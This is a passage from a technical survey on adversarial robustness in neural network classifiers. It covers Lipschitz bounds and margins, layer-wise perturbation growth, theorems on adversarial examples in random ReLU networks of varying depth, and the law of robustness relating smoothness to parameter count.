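A steeper network can be just as robust if its margin is also larger. Suppose two classifiers each decide by the sign of one output. The first has a Lipschitz constant of 117 and a margin of 234 at some input, so no perturbation shorter than 2 can change its decision. The second has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.005, but its margin is 0.001, so its guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than 0.2. The second network shrinks perturbations, but its guarantee is weaker because it shrinks the differences between classes even more.

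For a classifier with several outputs, the margin is the gap between the largest output and the runner-up. Brau and colleagues give the guaranteed radius in the l2 norm as

$$r(x) = \frac{\text{margin}(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

The √2 appears because one output can rise while the other falls. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states a similar theorem for general norms.

Brau and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. That margin is thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, but the network's answer was guaranteed not to change over a distance more than three times as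 large.

When training makes a network steeper, we can tell little about its robustness until we divide the margins by the slope. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, Khromov and Singh saw the steepest slope rise 63-fold during training. They used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which keeps falling as the correct output pulls ahead of the others, so margins tend to rise too. The slope also grew with a squared-error loss, which gives outputs a fixed target, so the choice of loss doesn't fully explain the growth.

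### Skip connections, normalisation and bottlenecks

Most modern networks aren't plain stacks of matrices and ReLUs. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the block computes x + F(x), and a small perturbation obeys

$$\delta_l = \delta_{l-1} + J_l \, \delta_{l-1}$$

where Jₗ is the matrix of slopes of F. If F has a gain of at most 0.1, the block's gain is between 0.9 and 1.1. After fifty blocks the total could be anywhere from 0.005 to 117. Where it ends up depends on direction. If F always adds its contribution at right angles to the perturbation, the gain is √1.01 per block and only 1.28 after fifty. The product bound is 117 in every case. Without the skip connections, fifty layers with a gain of 0.1 would wipe out the perturbation, and the image with it.

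A block with a skip connection can also be free of amplification altogether. One design that Brau and colleagues describe, known as CPL, computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|^2}\, \theta^{\top} \varphi(\theta x + b)$$

For a single number with θ = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has a slope of 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x. In general, the subtracted part can cancel or reverse a component of the perturbation but can't make the perturbation longer.

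Normalisation rescales the values inside a network. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number, which can be absorbed into W. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the current values and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a layer's values are all close to 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a perturbation moves each one up or down by about 0.01. The perturbation is about 0.1% of the signal before normalisation and 10% after it. The gain grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

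Attention, the core operation of transformers, causes a similar difficulty. It computes weights from the input and then applies them to the same input, and Brau and colleagues explain that this makes its slope unbounded over all possible inputs. Attention therefore has no finite operator norm to include in the product, although its slope at any particular input is finite and measurable.

A bottleneck is a layer with far fewer neurons than the one before, so it must discard some directions of its input. If a layer projects 1,000 values onto 10 directions without stretching them, a random perturbation keeps about a tenth of its length on average. An attacker who knows the weights can put the whole perturbation into the 10 directions that survive, so that the bottleneck doesn't shrink it.

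The signal can also disappear in an extreme bottleneck. Geuchen and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, replacing ReLU with a linear function can at most double the Lipschitz constant. This bound fails with two hidden layers. For example, suppose each hidden layer has one neuron, the weight between them is −1, and the second neuron has zero offset. The first neuron's output is never negative, so the second neuron's input is never positive and it always outputs zero. The network's output is then constant, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, while the linear version still responds to its input. This is very unlikely at large widths, but the proof for one hidden layer still doesn't carry over to deeper networks, for which Geuchen and colleagues needed a more detailed analysis of the gradients.

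### Measurements inside trained networks

Direct measurements of a perturbation's path through a deep network go back to 2017. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, compared the values fₗ(x) at each layer of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, for a clean image x and an altered copy x′:

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1}$$

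Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. They averaged this ratio over 30 adversarial images, each with an l∞ perturbation of at most 16 brightness steps. The relative perturbation grew through the layers, and at the top it was much larger than with Gaussian noise. They called this the error amplification effect.

A denoiser trained to restore the original pixels of adversarial images before classification removed much of the perturbation, but the remainder grew as it passed through the classifier and was close to its full adversarial level by the top layer. On the stronger attacks tested, accuracy was 13.8% with this denoiser and 14.4% without it. A second denoiser, trained to restore the classifier's outputs instead, produced images with more pixel error than the adversarial images themselves. Yet the perturbation at the top layer was about as small as for random noise, and accuracy rose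 to 69.2%. The direction of the remaining error evidently mattered far more than its size.

Another of their comparisons was between a denoiser with a bottleneck, which squeezed the image through a narrow middle section, and one with extra connections around that section. Against the weaker attacks, with a budget of 4, the bottlenecked denoiser left more than twice as much pixel error but gave an accuracy of 51.4%, against 20.0% for the other. It also cut accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%. It probably discarded fine detail indiscriminately, including the detail that carried the attack. All of these attacks targeted classifiers without the denoiser, so the accuracies don't show what would happen against an attacker who knew about the denoiser and aimed for the directions it lets through.

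*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows the same growth in pictures of a ResNet-50's activations. Adversarial images produced strong activations where their clean versions produced none.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that amplification explains why quantised networks, which round their internal values to a few levels to save memory and computation, are still vulnerable to small perturbations. Rounding can erase a small perturbation or enlarge it. If a neuron's value moves from 2.1 to 2.3, both round to 2 and the change disappears, but a move from 2.4 to 2.6 becomes a move from 2 to 3, five times as large. In the first layer of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, rounding to 3 bits reduced the average perturbation when the attack's budget was small and increased it when the budget exceeded about 3 brightness steps. In deeper layers, the perturbation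 has already grown into the range where rounding enlarges it. In a quantised VGG-16, another image classifier, they found that the perturbation grew with each layer, and grew faster with fewer bits.

Their remedy was to keep the layer gain near 1 by adding a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when W preserves all lengths. The results for the Wide ResNet under attack support the explanation:

| Training | Full precision | 5 bits | 1 bit |
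|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.3% | 30.2% | 9.0% |
| Strongest penalty on layer gain | 49.1% | 51.8% | 51.3% |

With the penalty, rounding helped slightly instead of hurting. These figures come from a one-step attack that is weak by current standards, so the difference between the rows is more trustworthy than the accuracies themselves.

More recent work often measures how well each layer separates the classes, a measure more closely related to the margin than perturbation size. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons one layer at a time. The loss at each layer controlled the ratio of distances between classes to distances within them. Under FGSM, accuracy fell more slowly in the deeper layers than in the earlier ones, and the whole network was more robust than one trained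 end to end, as is usual. So a perturbation doesn't necessarily do more harm as it passes through more layers. However, the tests used only MNIST and a small greyscale version of CIFAR-10, and the neurons had a tanh activation, which flattens out for large inputs and can leave a one-step attack like FGSM with little gradient to follow.

*A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (Craig, Andle and colleagues, 2023) proves that robust early layers can be enough to protect the later ones if each later layer depends strongly enough on the one before. But the proof assumes, among other things, that under every allowed perturbation, each later layer agrees with the correct label better than the previous layer by a fixed amount. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the layer-by-layer argument gives no reason to expect it of an ordinary network.

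### Networks with bounded layer gain

If every layer has a gain of at most 1, the product bound is at most 1 at any depth, and the margin alone gives a guaranteed radius. However, it is difficult to keep the margin from shrinking. Fifty layers that each shrink everything to 0.9 of its size would reduce the differences between classes to about 0.5% of their original size. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so neither the perturbation nor the signal changes size. They also tend to replace ReLU, which shortens a vector whenever it sets a negative value to zero, with functions such as the absolute value or sorting.

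*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists such networks as one of the two leading methods for guaranteed robustness in the l2 norm. The other is randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds with high probability.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best results for networks with bounded gain. The results are given as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least ε. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

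| Dataset | l2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and was trained on extra, artificially generated images. The ImageNet networks have two billion. These are large improvements on earlier networks of this type, but the budgets are small. An l2 budget of 36/255 is about 0.14, less than a tenth of the largest l2 change that an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet networks are also much less accurate on clean images than Inception v3, which classified 76.7% correctly in the 2017 tests by Liao and colleagues.

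The guarantee also depends on correct code. A common way to estimate an operator norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes K too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit in which a widely used certifier certified a model at a radius of 1.58 for 98.42% of MNIST test images, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), who present *Orthogonium*, a software library for such layers, also report that their tests uncovered critical errors in existing implementations. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

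Hu and colleagues also varied depth, using 400 ImageNet classes and an l2 budget of 1. At a fixed width, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, then levelled off at 26.8% with 128. The deeper networks in that comparison also had more parameters. When they held the parameter count at one billion, 32 blocks did best, at 30.0%, while 8 wide blocks reached 28.6% and 128 narrow ones 28.9%.

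## Do the adversarial examples of random two-layer networks persist at greater depth?

Mathematicians understand adversarial examples best in networks with random, untrained weights. They have proved that these networks have adversarial examples at any fixed depth, including two layers, if the layers are wide enough. In extremely deep random ReLU networks, the examples can disappear, but only because the network gives almost the same output for every input.

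An untrained network hasn't learned any correct labels, so these theorems define adversarial examples without them. The network has one output, and its sign is the network's decision. An adversarial example for an input x is another input very close to x that gets the opposite sign. The theorems fix x and take the probability over the random weights, so their results apply to most inputs from any dataset.

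### One gradient step in a two-layer network

Even a random linear function has adversarial examples. Let f(x) = w·x, where the d weights are independent Gaussians of variance 1/d and x has length √d. The output typically has size about 1, and w has length close to 1. Moving x a distance of about 1 along or against w, which is about 1/√d of x's length, is therefore enough to change the sign. Daniely and Mehalel point out that a much smaller perturbation almost never flips a random linear classifier, so 1/√d is the natural benchmark.

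Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that random ReLU networks of any fixed depth are just as fragile, up to logarithmic factors, if each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack was gradient flow, which follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. They conjectured that the shrinking widths were unnecessary. Bubeck and colleagues confirmed most of this conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, and showed that a single gradient step is enough. Their argument has three parts:

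1. The output is of order one. It is a sum of k terms with random signs, divided by √k, so the terms mostly cancel. For ReLU its typical size is about 0.71.
2. The gradient is of order one. For ReLU its length is also about 0.71.
3. The gradient is nearly constant nearby. With a smooth activation, moving a distance of 1 changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Together these mean that f is almost linear around x, so an attacker can use the step that would work on a linear function:

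$$\delta = -\frac{2 f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\, \nabla f(x)$$

This step has length 2|f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, which is of order 1, while the input has length √d. If the gradient were constant, the step would change the output from f(x) to −f(x). This is twice as far as needed to change the output's sign, so the sign still changes if the gradient varies slightly along the way.

The third part is harder to prove for ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. The gradient changes whenever a hidden neuron switches on or off, so Bubeck and colleagues bound the number of neurons that switch. For an image of 3,072 numbers, a move of length 1 in a typical direction turns the input by about 1/55 of a radian. The probability that a random neuron switches is this angle divided by π, or about 0.6%. In a wide network, these switches change the gradient by about 11% of its length. The proof has to cover every direction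 at once, because the attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights.

Bubeck and colleagues also note that with ReLU, moving in a single direction produces adversarial examples for different inputs. This direction is the sum of the hidden weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. About half of the hidden neurons are active at any given input, so the sum always has a large component along the gradient. Their theorem does not cover widths exponential in d or, for ReLU, a small window around k = d.

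### From two layers to any fixed number

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the one-step result to deeper ReLU networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. They consider a network with ℓ hidden layers, no offsets, and Gaussian weights. With probability at least 1 − p, one gradient step flips the sign, and its length satisfies

$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|} \le C^{\ell} \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{d}}$$

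where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the network. At a fixed depth, this is the 1/√d scaling again. But the constant in front grows exponentially with depth, so the theorem allows a deeper network to need a larger perturbation.

The exponential factor may come from the method of proof. Bartlett and colleagues bound the output above by a multiple of 2^ℓ and the gradient below by 1/2^(ℓ+1), so the bound on their ratio grows by a factor of 4 with every hidden layer. But they also show that the gradient at a fixed input points in a uniformly random direction. For a ReLU network without offsets, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of x's projection onto a random direction, which is typically about ‖x‖/√d at every depth. If depth matters, it must be through the third part of the argument, that the gradient is nearly constant.

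To control the gradient, the proof splits its change into one term per hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the gradient at x is the product W₃D₂(x)W₂D₁(x)W₁, where the matrices D again mark the active neurons. The difference between the gradients at x and a nearby point y is

$$W_3 D_2(x) W_2 \,[D_1(x) - D_1(y)]\, W_1 \;+\; W_3 \,[D_2(x) - D_2(y)]\, W_2 D_1(y) W_1$$

The first term isolates the neurons that switch in the first hidden layer, and the second term those that switch in the second. A network with ℓ hidden layers has ℓ such terms, each the product of three factors: the slope from the input up to that layer, the change in which neurons are active there, and the slope from that layer to the output. If few neurons switch in each layer and the slopes are moderate, the sum is small.

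The two-layer proof has only one such term, and in it the perturbation reaches the hidden neurons directly. In a deeper network, earlier layers transform the perturbation first, so the proof must show that a small ball of inputs around x is still small when it reaches layer j. This is done by checking a fine grid of points in the ball. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the ball's dimension, and the required bounds on the next layers' weights must hold at all of them.

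The narrowest layer matters here because the image of the ball after a layer with 100 neurons has at most 100 dimensions, however many the input had. The proof therefore starts a new, smaller grid at each layer narrower than all the earlier ones. The product of operator norms is usually far too large to be useful, but here it is needed only for the tiny gaps between grid points.

The narrowest layer also limits how far the near-linear region extends. The radius that the proof guarantees is proportional to the square root of the narrowest width, divided by a factor that grows rapidly with depth. For this radius to be large enough, the narrowest width must exceed

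$$(C \ell \log d_{\max})^{240\,\ell}$$

times log(1/p), where d_max is the largest width and C is another constant. This is a mild condition as widths go to infinity, because a power of a logarithm grows slowly. For actual networks it is hopeless. Even with one hidden layer, all widths equal and C = 1, the layers would need about 10⁷⁸⁰ neurons each. The theorem shows that depth alone doesn't remove the adversarial examples of random networks, but for networks of realistic size the evidence has to come from experiments.

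### Other activations, widths and architectures

Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the upper limits on width. The earlier proofs show that the network is nearly linear in every direction around x, but a one-step attack moves only along the gradient, so Montanari and Wu prove near-linearity only in that direction. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. They therefore split each weight matrix into the part that determines the gradient and a remainder that is still random, then work out how the output changes along the step.

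The theorem covers any fixed depth, any widths that grow with d, and almost any continuous activation whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. It also covers infinitely wide networks, which behave as Gaussian processes (random functions whose values at any set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution). So extreme width does not protect a random network from adversarial examples. The theorem doesn't apply to the hard threshold of a spiking neuron, which is not continuous.

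A threshold in the activation function can prevent adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu give the example of an activation that outputs zero until its input exceeds 1. If the network's input is much shorter than √d, no hidden neuron reaches the threshold, and a small perturbation doesn't change the output. The theorem excludes this case by fixing the input's length at √d.

Daniely and Mehalel prove that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in a random convolutional network of fixed depth. Their proof requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, and the number of channels must shrink from layer to layer.

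| Result | Depth | Widths | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two weight layers | Below exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat above d | Smooth or ReLU | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed | Narrowest above a power of the log of the widest | ReLU | One step |
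| Montanari and Wu | Any fixed | Any that grow with d | Almost any continuous | One step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Any fixed, convolutional | Channels shrink at each layer | Smooth | One step |

These theorems all show that a small perturbation is enough. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) proves that, in the limit of infinite width, a perturbation much smaller than 1/√d of the input's length is unlikely to be enough, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The result covers fully connected and convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling. The bound depends on how much pooling shrinks the image, but not on the number of layers or the variance of the weights.

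This result guarantees very little robustness for large inputs, because 1/√d shrinks as d grows, although the title calls it a robustness guarantee. The constants are also loose. For a fully connected network and an image of 3,072 numbers, the formula rules out adversarial examples with 90% probability only within a distance of about 1/70,000 of the image's length, far below the benchmark of 1/55. Random directions are much safer than the worst one. With the same probability, moving the image by 6% of its length in a direction chosen in advance doesn't cross a decision boundary.

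So for networks of fixed depth, upper and lower bounds establish how the distance to adversarial examples scales with input size. The proofs are much less informative about how that distance depends on depth.

### Why very deep ReLU networks stop responding

Bartlett and colleagues also prove that their theorem cannot hold at unlimited depth. They take a random ReLU network with at least d³ hidden layers, all of the same width k, where k lies between (ℓd)²⁰ and e^√ℓ. With probability at least 0.9, every pair of inputs x and y of length 1 satisfies

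$$\frac{|f(x) - f(y)|}{|f(x)|} \le C \sqrt{\frac{\log d}{d}}$$

For large d the right-hand side is well below 1, so the output has the same sign everywhere on the sphere. Multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so changing the input's length doesn't change the sign either, and there are no adversarial examples.

The cause is that ReLU makes different inputs look more alike. Suppose two inputs are perpendicular, as unrelated random vectors nearly are in high dimensions. After one ReLU layer, both have become lists of non-negative numbers, so they overlap wherever the same neuron is active. If the angle between two vectors is θ, the cosine of the angle after one more wide random layer is

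$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} + \Big(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\Big)\cos\theta$$

Perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0 and θ = π/2, so the formula gives 1/π, or 0.318. Putting the new angle back into the formula gives 0.494, and repeating this brings the cosine ever closer to 1. The probability that a random output neuron gives the two inputs opposite signs is the remaining angle divided by π:

| Hidden layers | Cosine | Chance of opposite signs |
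|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.318 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.494 | 34% |
| 6 | 0.777 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.872 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.3% |

In deep networks the chance is close to 3/ℓ. These figures assume very wide layers and two inputs chosen in advance. The theorem requires far more layers than the table might suggest, because an attacker can search the whole sphere for an exception. For an MNIST digit (d = 784), it requires about 480 million layers with at least 10²³¹ neurons each.

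Such a network has no adversarial examples because it gives every image the same class, like the one-neuron bottleneck that always outputs zero. This robustness is not a benefit of depth, since the network is useless as a classifier.

The collapse also shows that gradients can be misleading. At a fixed input, |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is still about ‖x‖/√d, even in a network with d³ layers. A linear estimate based on the gradient would predict an adversarial example as close as in a two-layer network, although none exists. The gradient must change direction long before the end of a step of that length. The function is almost flat over large distances but has small, steep ripples, and the gradient at a point measures the slope of a ripple. Montanari and Wu likewise observe that random networks become rougher with depth. Comparing shallow and deep networks only by gradient length could miss this difference.

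### Between fixed and extreme depth

Bartlett and colleagues write that they don't know how sensitivity falls with depth between these two cases. The question still seems to be open for plain ReLU networks.

Montanari and Wu argue that the collapsed network is a special case because it is unbalanced, meaning that almost all inputs get the same sign. A balanced network, which gives each sign to a sizeable share of inputs, must have adversarial examples at any depth. This follows from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, where any region that covers, say, half of the surface comes within a distance of order 1/√d of almost every point. Two such regions can't both be far from most inputs. (Montanari and Wu describe the collapsed network's depth as exponential in d, but the theorem needs only d³.)

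Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, turns this into a theorem with no limit on depth. The theorem applies to odd activations, those with φ(−x) = −φ(x), such as tanh. A network built from these without offsets satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so it is balanced. Only the first layer has to be random. Its random weights make every rotation of the input equally likely, so the geometric argument applies to any fixed input instead of just to most points on a sphere. There can be any number of later layers, with any widths and weights, as long as they are independent of the first.

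This shows that depth by itself doesn't remove adversarial examples, which the ReLU result alone leaves unclear. They disappear from very deep ReLU networks because these networks become unbalanced. Daniely also has to assume constant depth for ReLU networks.

For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, Daniely's theorem guarantees an adversarial example with 95% probability only within a distance of about a fifth of the input vector's length. In a convolutional network, the d in the bound is the number of channels at each position, which is three for a colour photograph, so the guarantee isn't useful for ordinary images. The proof doesn't use gradients, so it seems to cover neurons that output only +1 or −1, but not spiking neurons, whose 0-or-1 output isn't an odd function.

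The proof also doesn't show how to find the adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu suspect that a single gradient step will often fail to find one in very deep balanced networks, because the function is so rough. If they are right, depth could make random networks harder to attack with simple methods without making them more robust.

### Experiments on random and trained networks

Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one to six hidden layers of equal width. For each size, they drew 100 networks and 100 random inputs per network, and looked for the smallest gradient step that changed the sign of the output. With one hidden layer, the sign flipped for every input once both the input dimension and the width exceeded 50. Deeper networks also reached 100%, but the input dimension and width they needed grew with the number of layers.

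These results agree with the theory that adversarial examples persist at each of these depths and that the size at which near-linearity appears rises with depth. They also show that widths far smaller than the proof requires are enough. Still, when d is small, the 100% figure is weak evidence about small perturbations. The search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which for one hidden layer is a distance of about 14, while an input with d = 50 has a length of only about 7. The better evidence is that the average step needed to flip an input stayed roughly constant as d grew, at every depth tested, while the inputs became longer. That average excludes inputs that never flipped, so it is most reliable for the sizes where all of them did.

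De Palma and colleagues attacked random residual networks with three blocks. For inputs with about 100 or more values, the median distance to an adversarial example, relative to the input's norm, scaled as 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. They then trained the same architecture on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training hardly changed the distance for real MNIST images but reduced it by a factor of roughly three on CIFAR-10. The random networks were a fair guide to the order of magnitude of the distance in trained ones, but these experiments did not vary depth.

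Daniely and Schacham varied the depth in a small test. They trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons per hidden layer, to tell even digits from odd ones, and attacked 1,000 images with gradient descent. They scaled each image to a length of 28, so that the benchmark distance was 1. For most images they found an adversarial example within a few units, which is the same order of magnitude as the benchmark.

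Matching distances don't prove that the mechanism is the same. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour of random ones. Lazily trained networks do, and *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) shows that one gradient step flips their predictions too. Networks whose weights move further during training may not stay near-linear. If a network is linear over the whole attack budget, extra gradient steps gain nothing, because the first step already goes in the best direction. Some adversarially trained networks resist one-step attacks but fail against multi-step ones, so they can't be close to linear over that distance.

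Near-linearity isn't enough to make a network fragile. Bartlett and colleagues cite a training method by Qin and colleagues that keeps the network locally linear and still makes it more robust. A small perturbation can flip the sign of a linear function only if the function's output is small compared with its gradient. Random weights make that almost certain, since the gradient points in a random direction and has little overlap with the input. Training can change the gradient's direction and increase the output relative to the gradient, and no theorem about random weights limits the size of these changes.

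## Does the law that ties smoothness to network size hold beyond two layers?

The law of robustness applies to trained networks as well as random ones. It sets a minimum Lipschitz constant for any network that memorises noisy labels, and this minimum falls as the network gets larger. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) proposed it for two layers in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. A version for any depth followed in 2021, but it assumes the weights are limited in size. Without that limit, a three-layer network can have a Lipschitz constant below the law's minimum.

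### The two-layer conjecture

Draw n inputs at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions and give each one a random label, +1 or −1. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjecture that, with high probability, every two-layer network with m hidden neurons that fits these labels has a Lipschitz constant

$$K \ge c\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

where c is a constant. The activation function must be Lipschitz, but the weights can take any values. Suppose n is 50,000, the number of training images in CIFAR-10. Ignoring c, a network with 500 hidden neurons then has a K of at least 10, while one with 50,000 could have a K as low as 1.

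The labels fix the scale of the output, so a network can't lower its Lipschitz constant K just by shrinking its output. The margin at each training point is 1, so the Lipschitz guarantee covers a radius of 1/K. With 500 neurons, that radius is at most 0.1, while two random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.4 apart.

Because the points are so far apart, a smooth function can pass through all of them. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj build one from n ReLU neurons:

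$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 10\, y_i \,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i \cdot x - 0.9)$$

Neuron i is active only in a small cap around xᵢ. At xᵢ, the product xᵢ·x equals 1, so the neuron contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 times the label. If n grows no faster than a power of d, the caps don't overlap, so K is at most 10.

Far fewer neurons can fit the labels, though less smoothly. Each neuron has d weights to adjust, so about n/d neurons are enough. For 50,000 inputs of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 16 neurons, and under the conjecture K would then be around √d, or 55. A smooth fit would therefore take about d times as many neurons as the smallest network that fits the labels.

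Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved the conjecture when n is close to d and in some cases with polynomial activations. For general n, they proved the same bound only for the product of the layer norms, in networks without offsets. This result is much weaker because the product can be far larger than K.

They also trained two-layer ReLU networks on 10,000 random labels and recorded the steepest slope at 1,000 random points. With one neuron per label, the slope hardly changed as d grew. With 10n/d neurons, it grew roughly in proportion to √d. Both trends match the conjecture, but the conjecture covers all networks that fit the data, and training may have missed smoother ones.

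### A law for any model with p parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, replaced the number of neurons with the number of adjustable parameters, p. Up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise, they proved that

$$K \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

for any model that fits the labels more closely than their noise level, which it can do only by memorising some of the noise. A two-layer network has about md parameters, so this gives √(n/m) again. The parameters must be no larger than some power of n and d, and the inputs must satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. Under this condition, a function with Lipschitz constant K typically differs from its mean by only about K/√d on random inputs. Uniform points on a sphere and Gaussian points both satisfy it.

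The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone draws the data. To fit the labels, it must output +1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the others. At least one of these two values is a distance of 1 or more from the function's mean, and isoperimetry makes such an output very unlikely, with a probability of at most e^(−d/K²), ignoring constants. The inputs are independent, so the probability of fitting all of them is at most about e^(−nd/K²). With N functions to choose from, the probability that any of them fits is at most

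$$N e^{-nd/K^2} = e^{\log N - nd/K^2}$$

So a fit is plausible only if log N is at least nd/K². A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, but a finite grid can replace them if every network is close to one on the grid. With q grid values for each of the p parameters, log N is p log q. Setting this equal to nd/K² and dropping log q gives the law.

This argument allows for shared weights, so a convolutional filter counts once however often the network applies it. If most weights are zero, the number of non-zero weights replaces p, up to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that the law still holds when a large network is compressed into a small one.

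"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. MNIST images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly one to ten million parameters for 60,000 images.

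Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. Among other things, the experiments measured accuracy on test images under an l∞ attack, whereas the law concerns training error and l2 smoothness. The jump at 200,000 parameters is also about as close to one parameter per image as to the low end of the law's range, so it is weak support for the law. For ImageNet, they estimate that good robust models need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the two billion in the networks of Hu and colleagues.

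A large K can also come from a few steep places. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy labels even if its average squared slope is exponentially small. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) instead defines a ReLU network as robust if its answer stays constant in a ball around each training point. If the balls are small compared with the distance between points with different labels, this kind of robustness takes no more parameters than ordinary memorisation. A small network may therefore be stable near its training points even though the law implies that it is steep somewhere.

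### What depth does to the bound

For a network with D weight layers, with or without skip connections, Bubeck and Sellke obtain

$$K \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{Dp}}$$

again up to logarithms. The factor D comes from the grid. A change to an early weight passes through all the later layers, each of which may enlarge its effect, so the grid for a deep network must be finer. The number of values per parameter grows exponentially with D, which makes log N about D times larger.

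A two-layer network with 500 neurons and 3,072 inputs needs 1.54 million parameters. With that many parameters and 50,000 training points, the lower bound on K is about 7 for two layers and 1.4 for fifty. The theorem only rules out values below these bounds, so it doesn't show that a fifty-layer network can reach a K of 1.4. Bubeck and Sellke observe that the formula, taken at face value, favours using parameters for depth over width. But the bound's dependence on depth may come only from the way the proof counts networks.

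They can replace D with log B if the product of the layer norms is at most B, counting any norm below 1 as 1:

$$K \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p \log B}}$$

If B is at most polynomial in n and d, log B grows only logarithmically in n and d, so the bound barely depends on depth. This argument works well for networks with a layer gain close to 1. It doesn't help for wide random networks with an operator norm of 2.83 per layer, because log B is then 1.04 times the depth D.

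The factor D reflects a real advantage only if some deep network can fit noisy labels with a K exponentially smaller than its product of norms. Bubeck and Sellke knew of no such network, and they leave the role of depth open.

Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, approached the question by analyzing how well networks with bounded weights can fit random labels. For two layers, their bound matches √(n/m). For deeper networks, they find that a robust fit requires about log n layers of constant size, or about 11 for 50,000 points. That many layers can't be enough, because 11 narrow layers have far too few parameters to satisfy the general law.

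### A three-layer network that breaks the law

The law holds only if there is some limit on the magnitude of the parameters. Without one, a single parameter can select any function from a list of every function that might be needed. Bubeck and Sellke show how to build such a list into a three-layer network.

The signs of the d coordinates divide the sphere into 2^d cells. If there are n random inputs and n is at most 2^d/100, then with high probability at least three quarters of them are alone in their cells. A function that takes the right value in each of those cells fits the labels of those inputs. There are 2^(2^d) ways to assign +1 or −1 to the cells, and each gives one function for the list. Thin gaps between the cells let each function change gradually, which keeps K to the order of d^(3/2).

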